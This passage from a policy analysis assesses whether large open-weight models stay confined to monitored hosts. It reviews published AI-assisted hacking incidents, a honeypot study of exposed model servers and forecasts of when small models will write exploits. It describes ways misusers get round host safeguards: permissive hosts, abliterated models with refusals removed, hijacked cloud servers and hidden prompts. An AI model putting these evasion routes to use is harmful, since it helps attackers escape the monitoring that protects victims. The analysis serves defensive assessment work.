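The main objection to stricter hosting rules is that misusers will move to the most permissive host. If 20 of the 21 companies that sold access to Kimi K3 in October 2026 filtered requests perfectly, a determined person could still use the last one. The model would be just as capable there, and opening an account might take minutes.

Defenders of stricter rules reply that many people give up when something becomes inconvenient. Suppose, for example, that five of the 21 hosts don't enforce their rules, and a casual misuser tries hosts at random, with a 50% chance of giving up after each refusal. About 39% of such misusers would eventually reach a permissive host. If only one host were permissive, about 10% would. A misuser who never gave up would find one in both cases.

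The numbers are invented, and the assumption of a random search favors the defenders, because services such as Abliteration advertise that their models don't refuse and a misuser can find them with a web search. Even a casual misuser may therefore need only one search and $20, though that is still more trouble than typing a question into an account they already have.

Stricter rules at ordinary hosts are more likely to send criminals with modest budgets to permissive hosts than to stop them. This can still be useful, because permissive hosts may charge more, offer older models or disappear without warning, and their customers have to trust a company that may be careless or dishonest with their data. Investigators and payment companies also have fewer hosts to watch when misuse is concentrated. However, strict hosts lose the chance to notice these customers.

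Public usage data could help show how many customers switch hosts when one tightens its rules. When a host introduces an identity check or a filter on a known date, researchers could compare traffic for a particular model at that host and at its rivals before and after the change. If the rivals gained about as much as the strict host lost, most of the customers who left probably moved to them. If total use fell, some gave up or began running the model privately. Many honest customers would also have left for privacy or convenience, so the researchers would need a sample of prompts from hosts that store prompts.

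Until someone does this, an assessor should judge a model by the most permissive host that the misuser could realistically find and pay for, and record how long it takes to open an account there. For casual users, the default host in popular apps is also worth checking, since many of these users will never look for another.

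## Comparing the claim with recorded misuse

If the size of very large open-weight models pushes misusers towards supervised hosting services, attackers who use these models should mostly run them on such services, and the models they run privately should mostly be small. Hosts should also sometimes notice the misuse and stop it. Published incidents allow only a rough check of these predictions, because there are few of them, nearly all concern hacking, and several omit the details most relevant to this comparison.

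### A hacker who used DeepSeek's own service

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker who had handed much of the work of finding and attacking targets to a DeepSeek model. The hacker is one Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026). The settings that Unit 42 recovered show that the hacker's software sent its requests straight to DeepSeek's API, so the hacker was not running a private copy of the model, even though DeepSeek publishes its weights.

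DeepSeek therefore both developed and hosted the model, and every request passed through its computers. Unit 42 does not name the version, but DeepSeek's main models since V3 have had hundreds of billions of parameters, so this was probably a model that few individuals could run at full speed. The hacker also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models through Alibaba's cloud service, but hardly used them.

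A host looking for hacking would have seen many suspicious requests, although honest security testers send similar ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had an added reason to step in because the model's targets were mostly in China. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek. The hacker had also tried OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

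Unit 42 thinks controls like these pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model available. This is plausible and fits the worry that strict hosts mainly send determined misusers elsewhere. But Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it could not tell how much Codex contributed.

In the sessions Unit 42 recovered, every attack the model ran by itself failed. The confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organisations, came from attacks the hacker carried out by conventional means. The case is good evidence about where a misuser ran a large model, but weak evidence about how much the model helped.

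### State-affiliated groups and the cost of Kimi K3

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, reported in August 2026 that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving work to AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from several of these groups. The firm could not always identify the model, but said that DeepSeek's were popular because they performed well, were easy to customise and had weak safeguards against hacking. The report compares attacks before and after the groups began using AI, so other changes, such as more staff or new orders, may explain part of the increase.

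It is unclear from the story whether the groups used DeepSeek's service or ran the weights themselves. TeamT5 cited the low cost of running the models as an attraction, which could refer to either. Customising a model could mean fine-tuning a private copy or writing detailed instructions for a hosted one. An assessor should record where the model ran as "unknown", even though state-affiliated groups could afford servers.

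TeamT5's remarks about Kimi K3 support the claim more directly than any of the other cases. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, although they considered it more powerful than DeepSeek's models, and they believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. If they are right, its size kept experienced attackers from using a better model.

This comparison calls for caution because Moonshot had released the weights only four weeks earlier, which left little time for attackers to adopt the model and for researchers to catch them using it. Cost is also only a partial explanation, since any state-backed group could afford the 500-step intrusion described earlier, which would cost about $24 at Moonshot's price. But Kimi K3 costs about 4 to 17 times as much per output token as hosts charge for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a group running thousands of jobs might well prefer the cheaper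 model.

The same story describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking tools to at least four groups, for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) each. Two sales would have paid for the four linked Mac Studios that can hold Kimi K3. CyCraft, another security firm, found that the start-up had instead consulted ChatGPT, a closed model, during an attack on a Western think tank. A separate group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network. These attackers seem to have used whichever AI tools were convenient and didn't refuse their requests.

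### The attack on Taiwan's government

From 1 to 4 July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers used a group of AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. They compromised 85 sets of login details and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646*. The Israeli security firm Dream, which investigated the attack, called it nearly autonomous.

CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the only software it names is Hermes and OpenClaw. These are agent frameworks (programs that give a model tools and pass it instructions), not models. The hacker in Zhuhai used Hermes with DeepSeek's hosted service, so finding the framework doesn't show whether the model ran privately. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, an opinion article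 on Chinese cyberattacks, notes that Dream could not determine which model the attackers used.

Dream worked from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files totalling 160 megabytes. Even a model with one billion parameters needs about 500 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so the archive could not have contained the weights of a useful model. The attackers could have kept the weights on another machine or used a hosting provider.

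The number of agents is weak evidence of how the attackers ran their model. Lee reports that up to eight agents worked over the four days, and cheap private machines slow down sharply when they run several conversations with a large model at once. The attackers may therefore have used a hosting service, a proper GPU server or a smaller model, but no public evidence favors any one of these.

Taiwan's digital ministry said its own monitoring units first spotted the activity, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). No host has publicly reported seeing the attack, so if one was involved, it either missed the attack or did not disclose it publicly.

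### Small models, hosted and local

LameHug, malware found in July 2025, used a much smaller model. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered it in emails to government officials. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the malware sent requests through Hugging Face's hosted service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba developed for programming. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, attributes the use of LameHug in Ukraine to APT28, a group that Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence.

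At 4 bits the Qwen model takes up about 16 GB and would have fitted on one good consumer graphics card, so hardware did not force a state-backed group to use a host. Convenience is the more likely reason, since malware can contact a well-known service from any office computer, while sending 16 GB of weights to each victim would be slow and conspicuous. In the DeepSeek case too, the use of a host does not by itself show that the model's size was the reason for using one.

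Using a host did expose the operation to interruption. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, a review by the cloud security company Wiz, notes that requests to AI services probably left logs that the services could examine, and that the services could have cut off a continuing campaign. Malware of this type also has to carry an access key for the service, which the host can revoke. SentinelLABS therefore considers it fragile, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Hugging Face does not appear to have published what, if anything, it did about LameHug.

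Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that uses AI during live operations as a new phase of abuse. Wiz considered it less significant because, in the incidents it reviewed, the attackers could have generated and tested the code on their own systems beforehand. This would have worked more reliably and left no requests for a host to find. Attackers who did this would also not appear in a list of incidents like this one.

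PromptLock is ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, locally through Ollama. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, and nobody is known to have used it against a victim.

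The gpt-oss-20b weights take up roughly 10 GB at 4 bits, which many gaming computers can hold. OpenAI could not see the PromptLock prototype's requests. The prototype therefore shows that a small local model can be enough for one serious type of crime, at least in a laboratory, but it does not show that criminals work this way.

### Using other people's hardware

Misusers can also get around the hardware barrier by taking over machines that somebody else pays for. Google suspects UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, of running an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had broken into. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) calls this a "local" model, but it ran on the victims' cloud servers.

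A group of Chinese hackers ran AI on its victims' networks, so no outside AI host could see the requests. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that detection depended mainly on the victims' own security controls. The group targets medical, academic and military research organisations, which already use a lot of computing power, so an extra AI job is easy to miss. In some earlier intrusions, the group went unnoticed for more than a year.

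Neither account names the model or its size. An organisation that rents large GPU servers could unknowingly provide enough memory to run Kimi K3, but one with a few ordinary servers could not. According to SiliconANGLE, an attacker in a separate case in April 2026 used an exposed access token to start powerful GPU servers at the victim's expense. Identity checks on cloud customers would not have helped in either case, because the verified customer was the victim.

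Exposed model servers, like those SentinelLABS counted, offer an easier way to do the same thing. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) studied who looks for these servers. They built a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, that answered like an Ollama server but had no model behind it. They ran four copies for 84 days from 29 June 2026, two on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network.

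The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% were only queries about which software or models were available. Another 56,063 were attempts to use a model, mostly with trivial prompts such as simple sums, probably to check that the server worked. The researchers classed only 19 of the prompts as toxic, such as a request for instructions for making methamphetamine. Some visitors tried to install software that would use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

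These numbers measure interest rather than harm. Some of the traffic came from research scanners, and a single address sent up to 63,690 requests to one type of decoy, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people were looking. The decoys also gave only canned answers, so a visitor with a serious purpose might have noticed and left.

The models visitors requested are more informative. Forty-five addresses sent the decoys 3,832 requests to download models. Most of these requests used invented names to test what the server would allow, but 501 were for abliterated models. The example Elzer and colleagues give has 12 billion parameters, a size that an exposed machine could plausibly run.

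About 17% of the attempts to use a model were requests for one that runs in the cloud, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ollama can forward requests to hosted models, so if the owner of an exposed machine has set this up, a stranger can use a very large model through that machine. The company hosting the model can still read and filter the requests, but its records lead to the machine's owner. If the company bans the owner's account, the stranger can look for another exposed machine.

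Visitors also sent 172 hidden instructions telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Someone may have planned to resell the stolen access under the more capable model's name.

### Where the misused models ran

The table marks an entry "unknown" where investigators have not published the answer. It includes PromptLock for comparison, although PromptLock was never a real attack.

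| Case | Model and size | Where it ran | Who could have seen the requests | How it came to light | Publicly known action by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek, probably hundreds of billions of parameters | At a host (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek | The hacker's AI agent exposed the hacker's files | None by DeepSeek |
| State-affiliated groups, 2026 | Often DeepSeek, versions unknown | Unknown | DeepSeek, if the groups used its service | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs | None |
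| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Government monitoring and an online archive | None |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | At a host (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face | CERT-UA investigated emails | None |
| UNC6508, 2026 | Open-weight model, size unknown | On victims' cloud servers | The victims | Google's investigation | No AI host involved |
| PromptLock prototype, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, about 20 billion | Locally | The researchers | ESET found a sample | No AI host involved |

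Only one case has a confirmed route to what was probably a very large open-weight model, and that route was through a host. None of the published cases here confirms that a misuser ran a model of that size on a machine they owned or rented, and the only confirmed local model was small. This fits the claim, but one hosted case and one laboratory prototype are very weak evidence for it.

The evidence that hosts then restrain misusers is weaker. The hacker in Zhuhai was able to use DeepSeek's model throughout the recovered sessions, and nobody has reported that an open-weight host stopped any of these attacks. The claim also depends on misusers needing the large model, but LameHug's operators used one with 32 billion parameters.

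UNC6508 is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim, because the group avoided hosts without buying hardware or opening its own cloud account. That takes skill and access to a victim's systems, so it is more realistic for experienced hackers than for harassers or ordinary fraudsters.

### Whether hosts report abuse

Victims, security companies and a national response team found these cases, sometimes through an attacker's mistake. None became public because a company hosting an open-weight model reported it. Lee argues that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, and that this makes attacks with those models harder to trace and stop. DeepSeek states in its terms that it reports suspected illegal behaviour to the authorities, so it may have told Chinese officials about some cases, but that would not warn victims in Taiwan or Malaysia.

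Some developers of closed models publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In 2025 Anthropic also disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many it missed. Still, its reports show that a host can find serious misuse by monitoring its own traffic.

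Hosts of open-weight models could also report misuse publicly, but they have not. They may not look for it, may delete the evidence under zero-retention promises, or may ban customers without announcing it. An assessor can narrow down these explanations by asking a host how many accounts it closed for hacking, fraud or weapons work in the past year, and how it found them. A host that cannot answer probably does little monitoring.

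The number of published misuse cases depends on how much a company investigates and reports, so a company that never looks for abuse appears to have none. The count for Claude or ChatGPT therefore cannot be compared directly with the count for Kimi or DeepSeek.

### Why private misuse may never be found

Misuse of a model run by a hosting company is much more likely to appear in incident data than misuse on a private computer, because only hosted use leaves records with a company.

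Suppose 100 people misuse models through hosting services and another 100 misuse models they run themselves. If investigators discover 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public record will contain 20 hosted cases and 2 self-run ones. Hosting services would appear to account for 91% of misuse when their real share is half. These discovery rates are invented. Nobody knows the true ones, so an assessor cannot simply correct for the difference.

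The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the absence of cases. If ten groups were running Kimi K3 privately and each had a 2% chance of being discovered, there would be an 82% chance that none were publicly known (0.98 to the tenth power). If each had a 20% chance, that would fall to 11%. The lack of a recorded private Kimi K3 attack is therefore reassuring only if investigators usually find such attacks.

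The likely bias in the evidence depends on how each case was discovered. Cases that hosts find in their own logs all involve hosted models, so they can't show how common private use is. Unit 42 and Dream worked from attackers' own files, which could have revealed a private model just as easily as a hosted one. This evidence is less biased, but two cases are far too few to show how common private use is, and only one is known to have involved a host. Where the model ran in the other is unknown. If investigators keep finding exposed files and publish where each model ran, these cases would become the best sample available.

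Some misuse is also discovered through its victims. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers even if the attacker ran the model privately, but asking a privately run model how to make a weapon leaves no such traces. This is partly why known cases are concentrated in hacking, and it means that the pattern does not show that other misuse is rare.

Published incidents probably understate the use of small models as well as private use. When someone uses a small model to write a fraudulent email, the victim receives ordinary text, and investigators may never learn that a model wrote it. Attacks by autonomous agents attract more attention and more detailed study.

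An assessor reading a new incident report should look for the address to which the attacker's software sent its requests, since this usually shows whether the model ran on a hosted service or a private server. The exact version of the model also matters, because "DeepSeek" can mean anything from a small distilled model to one with 1.6 trillion parameters. If the report names a host, the assessor should also establish when the host closed the account and whether it did so before an outsider reported the attack. In the Zhuhai case, Unit 42 found API keys among the exposed files, so DeepSeek should be able to identify the account they belonged to.

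## Estimating how long the barrier lasts

The largest open-weight models keep getting bigger. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion two years later, about seven times as many. Over the same period, developers learned to get a given level of ability from much smaller models. The hardware barrier for any particular dangerous ability is therefore falling, which an official would miss by looking only at the record sizes.

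### Why the smallest capable model matters most

Suppose that a model currently needs 2.8 trillion parameters to write software exploits as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a model with 40 billion parameters can do it in 2028, anyone with a good gaming computer can run it at home, even if the largest open-weight model by then has 20 trillion. The growth of the largest models affects how much hardware a new ability requires at first, but how long the barrier lasts depends on how quickly developers can fit that ability into a smaller model.

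Smaller models have sometimes caught up with much larger ones very quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, although OpenAI never published the figure. GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A year later Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, scored 36%. It also did slightly better on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

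DeepSeek's models are a newer example. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how more fine-tuning, with no change in design, lifted the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash past the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on independent tests. DeepSeek had released both models only about three months earlier, in April 2026. In September, it began sending V4-Pro's customers to V4.1-Flash. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* puts V4.1-Flash at 552 billion parameters, while Li's paper on running it on a laptop puts it at about 750 billion. Both figures are less than half of V4-Pro's.

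Part of this shrinkage is easy, because the first model to reach a given level is rarely the smallest that could. But at 4 bits per parameter, V4-Flash still takes up about 142 GB, more than four times the 32 GB of memory on the best gaming GPU in Epoch AI's study.

### What one gaming GPU can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI published a study comparing the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming GPU with the best models of any kind. It found that the small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. To estimate this lag, Epoch AI drew a trend line through the top scores in each group and measured the average distance between the lines.

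| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The Intelligence Index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the three shorter lags aren't independent. The lag was much longer on LM Arena, which is based on people's preferences, than on the tests with fixed answers. However, the small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for the frontier, so that gap was closing.

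The size limit was 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time. At 4 bits each, plus a little for scaling factors, 40 billion parameters need about 22 GB. Epoch AI allowed roughly 7 GB more for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for overhead, for a total of about 31 GB of the card's 32 GB.

For a misuser with a long task, 8,000 tokens is not much. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models could already average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 16 GB. By the same arithmetic, the card could then hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Designs that compress the cache, like DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, would free some of that space.

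Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI also left out models that need ordinary memory as well as GPU memory, and including these slower setups would probably shorten the lag a little.

The study is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer edition in late November 2026. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded from the study that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That goes further than the evidence, since none of the study's four measures covers hacking, weapons work or long tasks.

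### How far behind open-weight models of any size are

Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. They show when an ability first becomes available for download, usually well before a model with that ability fits on a gaming GPU.

Epoch AI measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted back from the release of each model's weights to the first day a public closed model had scored as well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed models that were strong at agent work, such as programming and online research.

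In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models.

| Source | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
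| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each successive era of AI development. The lag in hacking has also shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag had grown slightly since October 2025. An assessor should therefore assume that the lag will stay near its present length.

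Public tests probably make the gap look too small. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build training exercises that closely resemble a public test. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combination of tests, yet they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better. On private tests, whose questions developers can't easily see, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind in 2026, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run open-weight models badly.

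If the true lag for the largest open-weight models is about twice what public tests show, the same could be true of models that run on a gaming GPU. Their lag would then be one to two years.

### How distillation moves ability into smaller models

Distillation is one of the main ways developers fit an ability into a smaller model. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had R1 answer many questions and write out its reasoning, then kept about 800,000 examples. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models to produce the same text. The small models could copy R1's reasoning methods instead of having to discover good ones by trial and error.

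DeepSeek's own tests show how much of R1's ability survived.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

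The 32-billion-parameter model kept about 90% of R1's score at a twentieth of the size, and it fits on one gaming GPU. Losses grew quickly below 14 billion parameters, especially in programming. Even the 14-billion-parameter model may have lost more than DeepSeek's figures show, since it scored only 48% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on that test in both DeepSeek's and Epoch AI's data.

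Distillation improved the small models a lot. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's own version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, 15 points less than the version trained on R1's answers. Four months later, DeepSeek distilled an improved R1 into a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. This model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and equalled the older 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, so the size needed for those scores had fallen to a quarter.

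A small model can store fewer facts, and, as with quantized models, tests made of short questions may miss losses that matter in long tasks. A distilled model also learns only from what its teacher writes. The Decoder suggested that this could explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking, since a model that learned partly from closed models with safeguards would have seen few examples of hacking.

An open-weight teacher with its refusals removed, such as an altered Kimi K3.1 Pro, removes that limit. If each answer took 5,000 tokens, 800,000 answers would cost about $60,000 at the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3. That is too much for a lone hacker, but a criminal enterprise could pay it and share the result. The enterprise would also have to check that the exploits worked, which takes skill and more computing.

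### Hacking ability in Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best public measurements. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. They also used the simulated company network described earlier, where the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than their refusals. The 76% average in the table comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

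| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Running the attacker's own code is the most serious result, because it can give the attacker control of the target. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved challenges in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but solved none in a harder set.

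Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was far better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the ability rising as training continued, and traced it to security material in the training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives a score. The company removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming work.

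Moonshot then compared models trained with and without the security material. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved about 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This is close to Kimi K3's ExploitBench score only by coincidence, since the tests differ.

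*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights help more organisations check their own software. Both arguments are reasonable, but removing some of the model's hacking ability achieved little. The removal took away 9.5 points after further training had added far more, and someone can regain those 9.5 points by fine-tuning the model on exploit exercises.

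The jump from 33% to 81% matters more for how long the barrier lasts. It took about three months and added no parameters, which means much of what Kimi K3 lacked was training rather than size. A smaller model could presumably improve in the same way. Size was already a poor guide to hacking ability in 2025, when CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. That model, with a trillion parameters, scored 40% on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, with at most about 120 billion, scored 49.5%.

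### When a gaming GPU might match K3.1 Pro

Suppose the target is a model with at most 40 billion parameters that solves about 81% of Moonshot's tasks. Two simple methods can estimate when someone will release one. Both rely on trends in general ability because no long record exists of how well small models hack.

One way to estimate when the barrier will end is to add Epoch AI's lag to the date when closed models reached the same level. By Raschka's measure, Claude Fable 5.1 matched K3.1 Pro's general ability on 1 September 2026. A lag of 6.3 months gives March 2027, and 12.4 months gives September 2027. If tuning to public tests hides half of the real lag, the 12.4-month lag is really about 25 months, which gives late September 2028.

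The other way is to estimate how fast the required model size falls. Going from 2.8 trillion parameters to 40 billion is a 70-fold reduction, or about six halvings. A model one sixty-seventh the size of GPT-4 matched its scores within a year, and the distilled R1 models shrank to a quarter of the size in four months. Both work out to one halving every two months. These examples are successes chosen in hindsight, so the size required for a typical ability probably falls more slowly.

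| Assumption | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Small models are 6.3 months behind closed ones | March 2027 |
| Small models are 12.4 months behind | September 2027 |
| The required size halves every 2 months | November 2027 |
| Small models are 25 months behind | September 2028 |
| The required size halves every 4 months | November 2028 |

A reasonable range is therefore from spring 2027 to the end of 2028, with late 2027 or early 2028 most likely. The estimate assumes that small models keep improving at roughly their recent pace, that 4-bit copies keep nearly all of the original's ability, and that someone releases a small model without effectively removing its hacking skills. It also assumes that 40 billion parameters are enough for writing exploits. If exploit writing depends on detailed knowledge of a great deal of software, a model of that size might gain the skill much later or never.

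Long tasks would push the date back by one to three months if the KV cache leaves room for only 25 billion parameters, because the required size would have to fall for another two-thirds of a halving time. Developers and governments could cause longer delays. Other companies could filter their training data more thoroughly than Moonshot did. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. It is unclear how the final rules would treat open weights.

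Some developers seem likely to train small models to find and exploit software flaws. Z.ai trained the larger GLM-5.3 to do this, and Epoch AI's researchers then used it to attack Firefox, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Companies that defend software have good reason to want the same skill in a small model they can run privately.

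### Memory prices and better chips

A gaming GPU with more memory would bring the date forward by only a few months. The move from the RTX 4090's 24 GB to the RTX 5090's 32 GB raised Epoch AI's limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, about half a doubling. If the required size halves every two to four months, that brings the date forward by one or two months. A hypothetical 64 GB card could hold roughly 100 billion parameters and would bring it forward by about three to five months.

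The memory shortage that has made large desktops so expensive works against this, because it also affects the makers of gaming cards, who may raise prices or put off adding memory. That would matter little to the many people who already own a suitable card. Even if an RTX 5090 cost $5,000, twice Epoch AI's figure, it would cost less than a quarter as much as the $22,299 Mac Studio that can run DeepSeek-V3.

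High memory prices are a bigger barrier to running very large models like Kimi K3.1 Pro at home than to running small ones, because very large models need much more memory. High prices also give developers and users more reason to prefer small models, which may speed up work on shrinking large ones.

An assessor can check the estimate by running the best model under 40 billion parameters on ExploitBench every few months. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's general level by late April 2026, so with a lag of 12.4 months, a small model would match that level in early May 2027. If no model of that size has reached Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench by then, the later dates in the table become more likely, but if one has already passed it, the assessor should plan for the earlier dates.
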